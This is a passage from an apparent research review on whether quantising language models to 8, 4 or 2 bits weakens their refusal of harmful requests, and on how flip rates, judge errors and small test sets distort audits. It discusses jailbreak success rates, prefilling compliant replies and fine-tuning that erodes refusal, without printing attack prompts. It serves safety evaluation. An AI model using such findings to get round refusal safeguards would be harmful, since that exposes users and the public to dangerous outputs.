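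### Whether rounding shrinks margins

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, question the noise model more directly. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantisation shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. A linear version of this idea is

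new margin = c × m + b

where c is below one and b is an offset that applies to every prompt.

Shrinkage alone can't flip a reply under greedy decoding, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same fact when it divides all of a model's logits by a constant, which changes the probabilities without changing any of the flips. Shrinkage makes a flip more likely when something else also moves the margin. If c is 0.8, a refusal that was one σ from the boundary is now 0.8σ away, and its chance of flipping rises from 16% to 21%.

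An offset has a larger effect on the refusal rate because it pushes every reply the same way. In the earlier example of 100 refused and 20 answered prompts at one σ, adding an offset of half a σ towards complying makes the model lose about 31 refusals and gain about 1. With an equal offset towards refusing, it loses about 7 and gains about 6, so the refusal rate hardly changes. An offset might explain why Kaya found that 4-bit quantisation shifted refusal rates in opposite directions in two models, which is hard to produce with symmetric noise.

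Other tests only partly support shrinkage. Shewale and colleagues found that round-to-nearest shrank their reward models' margins, by about two fifths in the smallest model. But when they fitted c and b on half the comparisons and predicted flips in the other half, adding these terms gave better predictions than noise alone in only 17 of 30 settings. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options instead of writing text, and found that rounding shifted its margins by an offset without shrinking them. So how margins change seems to depend on the model and the quantisation method.

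These studies agree much better on which decisions flip. When a decision that flipped under 4-bit rounding is paired with one that didn't, the flipped one had the smaller full-precision margin 91% of the time for Khan and Tiwari's model and about 93% for the reward models, where chance would be 50%. Estimating the number of flips is harder. Shewale and colleagues had an average error of 1.0 percentage point when they counted flips on 200 sample problems, compared with 2.4 points when they used the formula.

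A wide margin makes a flip unlikely but doesn't rule it out. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined Clef-flash, a model that answers questions by choosing between options. Questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test set but accounted for 86% and 90% of the flips in two 4-bit builds, and for 98% and 100% in two 8-bit builds. One of the 4-bit builds also flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had at least 90% confidence. Such flips are rare, but a service that handles millions of requests would see them regularly.

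The choice of test prompts also affects how many replies flip. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of the model's decisions on items similar to its training data and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the model was close to guessing.

### Flips and net shift

A flip rate and a change in the refusal rate measure different things. Suppose that between two builds, u replies out of n become harmful and v stop being harmful. Then

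flip rate = (u + v) / n

net shift = (u − v) / n

Flips in opposite directions add up in the first formula and cancel in the second. In one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, quantisation made 60 decisions worse and 59 better, so 4% of the model's decisions changed, but its accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%.

The clearest example for harmful requests is an 8-bit control that Kaya ran on three small chat models. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, which leaves many replies near the boundary between refusing and complying, and compared 8-bit builds with their 16-bit originals. The 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the originals token for token, and the judge's label changed for several per cent of prompts. The last two columns below are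 calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Labels changed | Net shift in harmful replies | Became harmful | Stopped being harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | about 29 | about 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | about 25 | about 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | about 5 | about 12 |

None of the three net shifts differs clearly from zero. If rounding favours neither direction, each flip is like a coin toss, and 29 of 54 going the same way is unremarkable. Random variation in the software doesn't explain the changed labels. Kaya used greedy decoding, and when the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B each generated 100 replies a second time, every reply was identical. Rounding did change these replies, but it didn't make the models measurably safer or less safe overall.

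The Qwen2.5-3B figures also fit the bell-curve version of the earlier example better than the version with equal distances. The original model gave about 101 harmful replies and 461 others. The harmful replies flipped about four times as often as the rest (25% compared with 6%), which nearly offset the flips in the other direction from the larger group. Shewale and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. Among comparisons within two σ, those a reward model had originally got wrong flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as those it had got right.

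Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models for social bias and also found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was uncertain about them.

Users can get different replies from a build even when its overall refusal rate hasn't changed. If it starts refusing 25 requests and stops refusing 25 others, the requests it no longer refuses might include the more dangerous ones, and you couldn't tell from the average. But a high flip rate isn't evidence that a build has become less safe.

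### Flips without any change to the weights

Replies near the boundary also flip when nobody has changed the model. Most chat programs don't decode greedily. They draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. If only two opening tokens are possible, the chance of drawing the less likely one is

1 / (1 + e^(|m|/T))

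where T is the temperature. With a margin of 2, a refusal gives way 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 12% of the time at 1.0. Shrinking the margin has the same effect here as raising the temperature, so shrinkage can weaken refusal under sampling even if it would flip nothing under greedy decoding.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four full-precision chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the decision varied between runs for 18% to 28% of prompts. These figures aren't comparable with a flip rate between two builds, because the decision has many more chances to change across 20 runs than across two.

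Larsen measured each prompt's stability as the share of its replies that had the most common label. Average stability fell as the temperature rose, from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. It was below 1 even at temperature 0, probably because calculations on graphics processors don't always repeat exactly. Prompts that a model complied with more often were also less stable.

The unstable prompts look like borderline ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Prompts containing words like "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Larsen didn't measure margins, so these results support the margin account only indirectly.

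Sampling can change about as many labels as quantisation does. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights twice with sampling, the two runs disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both rates are higher than those for the 8-bit builds under greedy decoding. An audit that samples one reply from each build and attributes every difference to quantisation would count a lot of ordinary sampling variation as an effect of quantisation.

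### Counting only lost refusals

Some measures count flips in one direction only, such as the share of the original model's refusals that a build no longer makes. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts and answers 100, all one σ from the boundary. Noise turns about 16 refusals into answers and about 16 answers into refusals. The refusal rate is still about 50%, but the measure shows a loss of about 16% of refusals.

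Kaya's 8-bit control shows the same problem with real replies. Of the 461 replies from Qwen2.5-3B that were not harmful at full precision, about 29, or 6%, became harmful. The overall rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 points, so the 6% figure alone overstates the loss of safety. It counts changes in only one direction, so rounding, sampling and labelling mistakes can raise it but can't cancel out. This matters for experiments on quantising the attention cache (the stored values that a model reuses as it writes), because some of them, including *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, report lost refusals. Counting lost refusals is still useful for finding individual failures, but showing that refusal has weakened overall also requires counting the refusals gained.

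### Small test sets and judge errors

Flips that cancel out on average can still leave a sizeable difference in a small sample. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to estimate the smallest net shift that a comparison of two builds can reliably detect:

smallest detectable shift ≈ 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of prompts)

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The formula gives these values, in percentage points:

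| Prompts | 5% of replies flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 250 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If 5% of replies flip in a test of 100 prompts, a standard test wouldn't count the result as significant even if all five flips went the same way, because five coin tosses all match about 6% of the time. An audit of 100 prompts that finds no significant change therefore rules out only a large one. Kaya saw this when checking a reconstructed copy of a 4-bit build, which shifted by 0.7 points on the first 150 prompts and by 4.8 points on all 562. Zhuang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of flips in each direction so that readers can judge the uncertainty.

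Judge errors tend to inflate the number of flips and shrink the net shift. If a judge mislabels 5% of replies at random, 9.5% of prompts (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) will appear to flip even when the two builds behave identically on every prompt but word their replies differently. If a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true net shift of 10 points will be measured as 7.5, because the true shift is multiplied by the difference between those two rates (0.80 − 0.05).

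False flips can outnumber real ones when real flips are rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether refusals change when a server processes several requests together. The judge's safety labels changed on 0.51% of the comparisons. A check of 63 apparent flips found only 17 genuine ones, which lowered the estimated flip rate to 0.16%.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that running a judge at temperature 0 doesn't make its verdicts fully repeatable. The setting also doesn't make different judges agree. When two judge models labelled the same 35,040 replies in Larsen's study, one classed 1,955 as compliant and the other 2,915, a difference of 2.7 percentage points.

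## What audits of quantised models have found

An audit gives an original model and its quantised builds the same harmful requests and compares how often each refuses. The first audits were fairly reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that Llama 2 models at 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness scores, and that quantisation generally did less harm than pruning, which deletes weights.

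*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested Vicuna-13B. Al Hakim and colleagues report that quantisation helped the model resist jailbreak prompts written for a different model but made direct attacks more successful. The experiments with random noise suggested the same pattern. Newer audits cover many more models and methods, and their results differ more sharply.

### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

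Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a quality check but refuse harmful prompts much less often. The audit covers six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Forty are GGUF files, from full precision down to 2 bits, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. Kadadekar gave each build ordinary tasks, such as summarising and writing code, and scored the output for coherence and similarity to reference answers. Each build also received 220 harmful prompts, of which 100 were plain AdvBench requests and 120 were jailbreaks.

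Ten builds, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, kept their quality scores while their refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds also refused less, but their quality fell too, so a quality check would probably have caught them. According to a judge model's labels, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF builds at 5 to 8 bits and in Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit GGUF format.

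The size of the losses depends heavily on the labelling. The falls of 11 to 68 points come from a keyword detector, which misses contractions such as "I can't". A longer technical report on the same data, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), also gives refusal rates from the judge model, Gemma 3 12B:

| Model | Build | Keywords: original | Keywords: build | Judge: original | Judge: build |
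|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | 93.6% | 31.8% | 100% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 93.6% | 25.5% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2-bit GGUF | 93.6% | 36.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | 76.4% | 53.6% | 100% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 76.4% | 55.5% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AWQ | 84.1% | 59.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPTQ | 84.1% | 36.4% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
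| phi-2 | GPTQ | 58.6% | 3.2% | 70.0% | 41.9% |

The AWQ and GPTQ builds in this table lost 16 to 44 points of refusal by the judge's labels, so the keyword list alone doesn't explain their losses. But the 2-bit GGUF build lost 57 points by keywords and only 2 by the judge's labels.

Three of Kadadekar's ten builds are GGUF files, at 2 or 3 bits. By the judge's labels, their refusal rates fell by 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all short of the 10-point fall that Kadadekar required. Kadadekar reports that all ten builds stayed in their categories when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled the responses. That is hard to reconcile with these rates unless the categories depend on the keyword scores. The paper also gives maximum changes by the judge's labels of 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, which are larger than those in the technical report, so even the judged figures are approximate.

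### Audits that found smaller or mixed changes

Prasad and Pal reached a very different conclusion about AWQ in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They tested nine chat models from six families at full precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models labelled about 2,000 replies from each of the 161 configurations.

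AWQ kept or lowered the attack success rate in seven of the nine models. This is weak evidence that AWQ makes models safer, because if AWQ had no effect, seven or more models would still show this result at least 9% of the time. It is better evidence against a large, general loss of refusal. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine at full precision, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

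Temperature affected the stability of individual decisions more than precision did. In vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The effects of quantisation and high temperature didn't systematically compound.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that the safest quantisation method depends on the model. They compared AWQ with QUIK, AQLM and QuIP#. QUIK leaves the most important weights unrounded, while AQLM and QuIP# encode several weights together as one entry in a codebook instead of rounding each weight separately. The main test used 1,067 English prompts that GPT-4o had rated as likely to be refused. The figures below are the share of replies that the judge labelled safe.

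At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B was about as safe with QUIK as at full precision (93.3% compared with 93.1%), but its safety score fell to 89.5% with AWQ and 84.4% with QuIP#. For Mistral-7B, AWQ preserved safety better than QUIK, lowering the score by 1.7 points compared with 8.4. According to Kaya's summary of a later version of the study, which covered 66 quantised variants, no method was consistently the safest.

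At 2 bits, the two models lost 4.0 and 6.9 points with AQLM, and 8.8 and 14.7 with QuIP#. Human labellers confirmed the loss for Llama with 2-bit QuIP#, marking 13.5% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7.4% at full precision. Small models may be affected most at 2 bits. Park and colleagues (2026), also summarised by Kaya, gave GGUF builds the start of a compliant reply and found that 2-bit failures were concentrated in the smallest models.

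Agnihotri, Xu and Vath found a similar effect of size at 4 bits in *Jagged Robustness* (2026). They used SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and had a language model judge the replies. Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of 300 requests at full precision, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with a plain 4-bit format. The increase with the plain 4-bit format is 4.3 points, or 13 replies. It may be chance, because if 10% of replies flipped, a test of this size could reliably detect only a shift of about 5 points or more.

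The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed much more. The plain 4-bit format raised its compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% at full precision. In one example, the model answered a request for an insult by repeating a phrase about "insinuating". Part of the apparent drop in refusal therefore occurred because the model could no longer write coherently. With AWQ, compliance rose by only 3.6 points and 7.6% of replies were incoherent.

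### How labelling can create a loss

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured how much of an apparent loss comes from the labelling. They separate two effects:

measured change = true change + change caused by the measuring instrument

A refusal detector can show a change that didn't happen if its error rates differ between the original and quantised models. Suppose both models refuse 80% of requests, but the quantised model words its refusals less predictably. If a keyword list matches 90% of the original model's refusals and 70% of the quantised model's, measured refusal falls from 72% to 56%. Error rates that are the same for both models only shrink a real change, as in the earlier example of a judge.

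One audit tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on all 520 AdvBench requests, at full precision, in 8-bit LLM.int8() and in 4-bit NF4. Its first keyword list found only a third of the refusals in a sample labelled by people, partly because one model family used a curly apostrophe that the list didn't match. The sample deliberately included known failures like this, and the list found 60% of the refusals outside those cases.

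With a corrected list, NF4 significantly reduced refusal in four of the eight models, by 4.0 to 18.5 points, and significantly raised it in none. The average fall across all eight was 4.7 points. After calibration against the human labels, the average rise in harmful compliance was smaller, at 2.6 to 3.0 points. That calibration is uncertain because it rests on only 100 replies, and the two labellers' agreement on which were refusals was only 0.43 out of 1.

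In Kadadekar's results, phi-2's GPTQ build refused 3.2% of requests according to keyword matching and 41.9% according to the judge's labels. Banterhearts found that the most common opening phrase made up a smaller share of refusals in builds whose refusal rates fell more. A keyword list exaggerates the loss of refusal under these conditions.

### Methods that also train the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses outside Kadadekar's audit in *Q-resafe*, most of them from methods that involve training as well as rounding. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with three such methods: AQLM with fine-tuning; LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights while simulating the rounding; and QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a quantised model. Each method used one of three small data sets, containing ordinary conversations, text that indirectly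 encourages compliance, or directly harmful examples.

The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for 4-bit Llama 2, which started at 0.3%:

| Method | Ordinary conversations | Indirectly harmful data | Directly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Gemma showed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 9.2% to between 21% and 39% with ordinary conversations, and to between 53% and 70% with harmful data. The exact values are uncertain because the paper's text and tables differ by as much as 15 points.

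Rounding probably caused little of this. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are about a seventeenth as large, Llama's attack success rates with ordinary conversations were still 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit models should have stayed close to the original. Even training on harmless data can weaken refusal, and it seems to have caused most of the weakening here.

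AWQ doesn't train the model, so Chen and colleagues tested it by varying how the model samples its tokens. With the same sampling settings, attacks succeeded 42.4% of the time on 4-bit Llama and 25.1% on the full-precision model. Across six settings, 4-bit AWQ raised the attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma.

Chen and colleagues showed that harmful training data is dangerous, but they didn't vary the sample of text that AWQ uses to choose its scales. Their results therefore don't show whether the ordinary calibration text used by AWQ or GPTQ affects refusal.

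### Other languages and dynamic quantisation

An audit in English may miss losses in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages, and had a language model label each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows how many points 4-bit quantisation added to the share of safe replies, or took away:

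| Model | Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

Every build lost more safe replies in Korean and Arabic than in English. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so narrower margins in the other two languages might explain part of the difference. Symmetric noise can't explain all of it, because it would have pushed Llama's share of safe replies in Korean up from 15.2% at full precision towards 50%, but GPTQ lowered it to 6.9%. Some of the lost replies may have become invalid rather than harmful.

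The same study found that dynamic quantisation, which sets the scale for rounding activations while the model runs, was more stable than static quantisation, which fixes its scales beforehand. However, the two dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), used 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ, both static, used 4. SmoothQuant, a static method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, is the fairer comparison. On Llama and Qwen, it was almost as stable as the dynamic methods, so the extra bits probably matter more than setting the scales dynamically.

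Quantising Gemma with SmoothQuant broke the model, which gave irrelevant or invalid replies. Two automatic classifiers scored its attack success rate as 100%, and Al Hakim and colleagues rightly excluded this version from their later comparisons.

Multiple-choice safety tests can mislead too, because choosing the right answer to a question about safety is evidently a different ability from refusing a harmful request. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on SafetyBench, one such test, from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the same build's attack success rate on a set of English harmful requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Kharinaev and colleagues found that the original model and a version with its refusals removed both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench.

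### The audits compared

| Audit | Models | Methods | Prompts and labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7.6B parameters | GGUF at 2 to 8 bits; 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | Plain requests and jailbreaks; keywords and judge models | AWQ and GPTQ lost 12 to 68 points of refusal by keywords; GGUF at 4 to 8 bits was steady by the judge |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | 8-bit GPTQ; 4-bit AWQ | Six temperatures; six judge models | AWQ kept or lowered attack success in seven models and nearly doubled it in one |
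| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM at 4 or 2 bits | Requests likely to be refused; judge and human labels | The safest 4-bit method differed between models |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA at 2 to 8 bits | AdvBench; attack success rate | Training on harmful data did most damage |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Three 8-bit methods; 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | English, Korean and Arabic; classifiers and a judge model | 4-bit losses were larger outside English |
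| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, under 2B parameters | 8-bit LLM.int8(); 4-bit NF4 | AdvBench; keywords, classifiers and human labels | NF4 raised harmful compliance by about 3 points on average |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Plain 8-bit and 4-bit formats; AWQ | SORRY-Bench; judge model | Small changes in the 4B model; the plain 4-bit 1.7B model was often incoherent |
| Park and colleagues | GGUF builds of several sizes | Down to 2 bits | Start of a compliant reply supplied | Failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models |

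### Why results for the same model conflict

Two audits found different effects of AWQ on refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ build's refusal rate fell by 23 points, whether refusals were counted by keywords or by the judge's labels. Kaya tested the same model on 400 jailbreak prompts and found that a plain 4-bit build complied 10.3 points less often than the original, while an AWQ build showed no such shift.

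Labelling and group size are unlikely to explain this gap. Both measures agree on Kadadekar's result, so the labelling can't be responsible for it. Kadadekar used groups of 128 weights and Kaya used groups of 64, but that difference barely changes the size of the rounding error.

Kadadekar and Kaya used very different prompts. By the judge's labels, Kadadekar's original model refused every prompt, so its refusal rate could only fall, while Kaya's complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so its rate could move either way. These starting rates could affect which way refusal shifted, but a model that refuses nearly everything usually does so by wide margins, which makes Kadadekar's 23-point fall harder to explain.

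Calibration data is harder to rule out as a cause. Kadadekar used AutoAWQ's default settings, and Kaya used the AWQ implementation in mlx-lm. But GPTQ uses calibration text quite differently, and Kadadekar's GPTQ build lost almost the same amount as the AWQ build. The choice of text could therefore explain the losses only if it harmed both builds.

The most suspicious difference between the two audits is the baseline. Banterhearts ran the GGUF files, including the full-precision originals, in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. None of its 51 combinations is a full-precision model in Transformers, so any difference between the two programs looks like an effect of AWQ or GPTQ. Kaya compared each build with an original in the same program, used each model's default chat template (the markers and standing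 text that surround a user's message) and held constant the date that Llama's template inserts.

Banterhearts states that all formats received the same prompt templates, but Ollama normally adds its own chat template. Small differences in the text around a prompt can matter a lot, as Peng and colleagues found when they removed Mistral's system prompt.

The quality scores also suggest that something besides rounding changed. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build scored 8.5 points higher than the original on one measure of similarity to reference answers and 27.3 points higher on another. Removing three quarters of the bits shouldn't improve a model this much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the build complying with harmful requests instead of giving short refusals. But the quality tests consisted of ordinary tasks, which the original had little reason to refuse.

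Other audits of the same models point the same way:

| Model | Kadadekar's change in refusal, by keywords | Another audit's change in refusal or safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −62 points (AWQ), −68 (GPTQ) | −0.4 (NF4, Abbas and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −25 (AWQ), −48 (GPTQ) | −0.8 (NF4, Abbas and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −14 (AWQ), −19 (GPTQ) | +0.6 (AWQ), −0.1 (GPTQ), in English (Al Hakim and colleagues) |

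NF4 is a different method, so the first two rows don't prove that Kadadekar's builds were tested wrongly. The third row compares the same methods on the same model, though with different prompts.

The program used to run a model can't explain every difference in refusal rate. Kadadekar ran both the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B in Transformers, and their refusal rates still differed by 13 percentage points by the judge's labels. The model's quality also collapsed, so the builds may have been faulty. Kaya had this problem with a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, which failed outright and had to be left out of the study.

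A mismatch between the two programs is therefore the most likely cause of much of the conflict, but nobody has confirmed this. Someone could test it by running the full-precision models in Transformers with Kadadekar's prompts and checking whether they refuse as often as they do in Ollama. Until then, the 68-point fall is weak evidence about GPTQ in general.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A build can refuse more harmful requests without being better at recognising them. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Kaya concludes that it had become more reluctant to answer prompts in that style, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

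Most of these results cover only harmful prompts. Kadadekar classes a build as over-refusal if its quality fell while its refusal of harmful prompts rose, so the category does not measure refusal of harmless ones. Prasad and Pal saw attack success fall in some models, but this is similarly ambiguous without a matching test on harmless requests.

Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B harmless requests from real users. The plain 4-bit format reduced the share it answered successfully from 66.0% to 57.7%. An unsuccessful answer may be a poor attempt rather than a refusal, so this doesn't measure over-refusal. But it shows that a build can become less useful on harmless requests without becoming safer on harmful ones.

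### What holds at each precision

Rounding to 8 bits rarely changes refusal much. In Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF builds, refusal changed by at most 2.6 points by the judge's labels. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, the two dynamic 8-bit methods changed English MultiJail results by about a point or less. Abbas and colleagues found a significant change in one of eight models, which refused 10.2 points more often. That result calls for caution, because they also found that LLM.int8() can reply differently to the same prompt depending on which other prompts are in the batch.

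Chen and colleagues' AWQ results are the main exception. Under the same sampling settings, attacks on the 8-bit Llama 2 succeeded 3.4 to 15.9 percentage points more often than attacks on the original, almost as large a rise as at 4 bits. The quantisation error at 8 bits is small and should do far less damage than the error at 4 bits, so it is reasonable to suspect an unnoticed difference in how they ran the models here too.

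At 4 bits, the English refusal rates of most builds of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters change by a few points, in either direction. Some builds lose more, including SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B with QUIK. No method is reliably the safest, although Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points on all six of Kadadekar's models. Models with weak refusal at full precision may be at more risk of losing it, but phi-2 is a counterexample. Measured by keyword matching, it refused 58.6% of requests at full precision and 55.0% at both 4 and 2 bits in GGUF.

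There is little evidence at 3 bits. Refusal rates in Kadadekar's 3-bit GGUF builds changed by up to 8.2 points by the judge's labels, with the largest change being an increase in phi-2. Chen and colleagues used ordinary conversations as training data and found that the attack success rate against Llama 2 rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 bits with AQLM, and from 42.3% to 67.3% with QLoRA. AQLM and QLoRA include training, so these results aren't directly comparable with Kadadekar's.

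Most audits find some damage at 2 bits, but it is unclear how much of that damage is a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues' human labellers found nearly twice as many unsafe replies from one 2-bit build, but also far more gibberish. The refusal rates for Kadadekar's 2-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B, 36.8% by keyword and 97.7% by judge, are too far apart to support a firm conclusion. Banterhearts suggests that judges may count some garbled text as refusal. The quantisation method also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B was safer with 2-bit AQLM (89.0%) than with 4-bit QuIP# (84.4%).

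### Large and current models

The audits provide little evidence about the largest open-weight models. Apart from the 13-billion-parameter models in the early tests, the models named above have at most about 8 billion parameters. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 or 70 billion parameters without a matching test. The largest quantised model mentioned so far whose refusal was measured is Ferrara's Qwen3.6-27B, which kept refusing directly harmful requests even below 3 bits per weight.

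Larger models may be steadier under quantisation. Al Hakim and colleagues note that in Kharinaev and colleagues' results, larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods than smaller ones. Shewale and colleagues also found fewer close decisions in larger reward models. But the evidence is weakest at 2 or 3 bits, and people have more reason to quantise large models that far because the models may otherwise not fit in memory.

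Most of the models are also old. Llama 2, phi-2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. SmolLM3 and Qwen3, from 2025, are among the newest. Developers have changed their safety training since, so a newer model may have wider or narrower margins than an older one of the same size.

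## Does the size of the rounding error matter, or its pattern?

Differences in prompts, programs and labels explain some of the disagreement between audits, but two builds could also refuse differently because rounding changed their weights differently. If only the size of the rounding error matters, any change as large as 4-bit rounding would shift a given model's refusal rate in the same direction, and audits would disagree because they tested different models. If the pattern matters, the direction depends on which weights rounding raised and which it lowered. Two 4-bit builds of the same model could then shift in opposite directions, so auditors could learn little about one by testing the other.

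Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this question for general performance in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* They replaced the rounding errors of 8-bit BLOOM and LLaMA models with artificial errors of the same norm and tested the models on Lambada, a word-prediction task. In BLOOM the artificial errors did about as much damage as real rounding, but they significantly reduced LLaMA's performance. Whether the errors followed a bell curve, a flat distribution or a fixed size with random signs made little difference. Their placement mattered much more. Errors concentrated on large values did the least harm, while those on small values almost destroyed the models' performance. So even for ordinary abilities, the norm alone didn't determine the damage.

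### Why perplexity and refusal may respond differently

There is still a good theoretical argument that size matters for perplexity. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, showed that for small errors

expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + Σ αₗ tₗ²

Here tₗ is the size of layer l's rounding error divided by the norm of the layer's weights, and αₗ is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantisation method. Two methods with equally large errors should therefore raise perplexity equally, and halving the error should cut the rise to a quarter. The formula predicted measured perplexity well from 3 to 8 bits.

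The square comes from an assumption that training has left the weights at a low point of perplexity. A small step away from a low point raises perplexity whichever way it goes. But training doesn't leave each prompt's refusal margin at a low point or a high point. If E is the rounding error, the margin m changes by roughly ∇m · E, as in Ferrara's account of flips, and this quantity can be positive or negative. The two approximations make different predictions:

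| Change to the error | Rise in perplexity | Movement of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse its sign | Same | Opposite |
| Halve it | A quarter | A half |
| Replace it with a random error of equal size | Same | Either direction |

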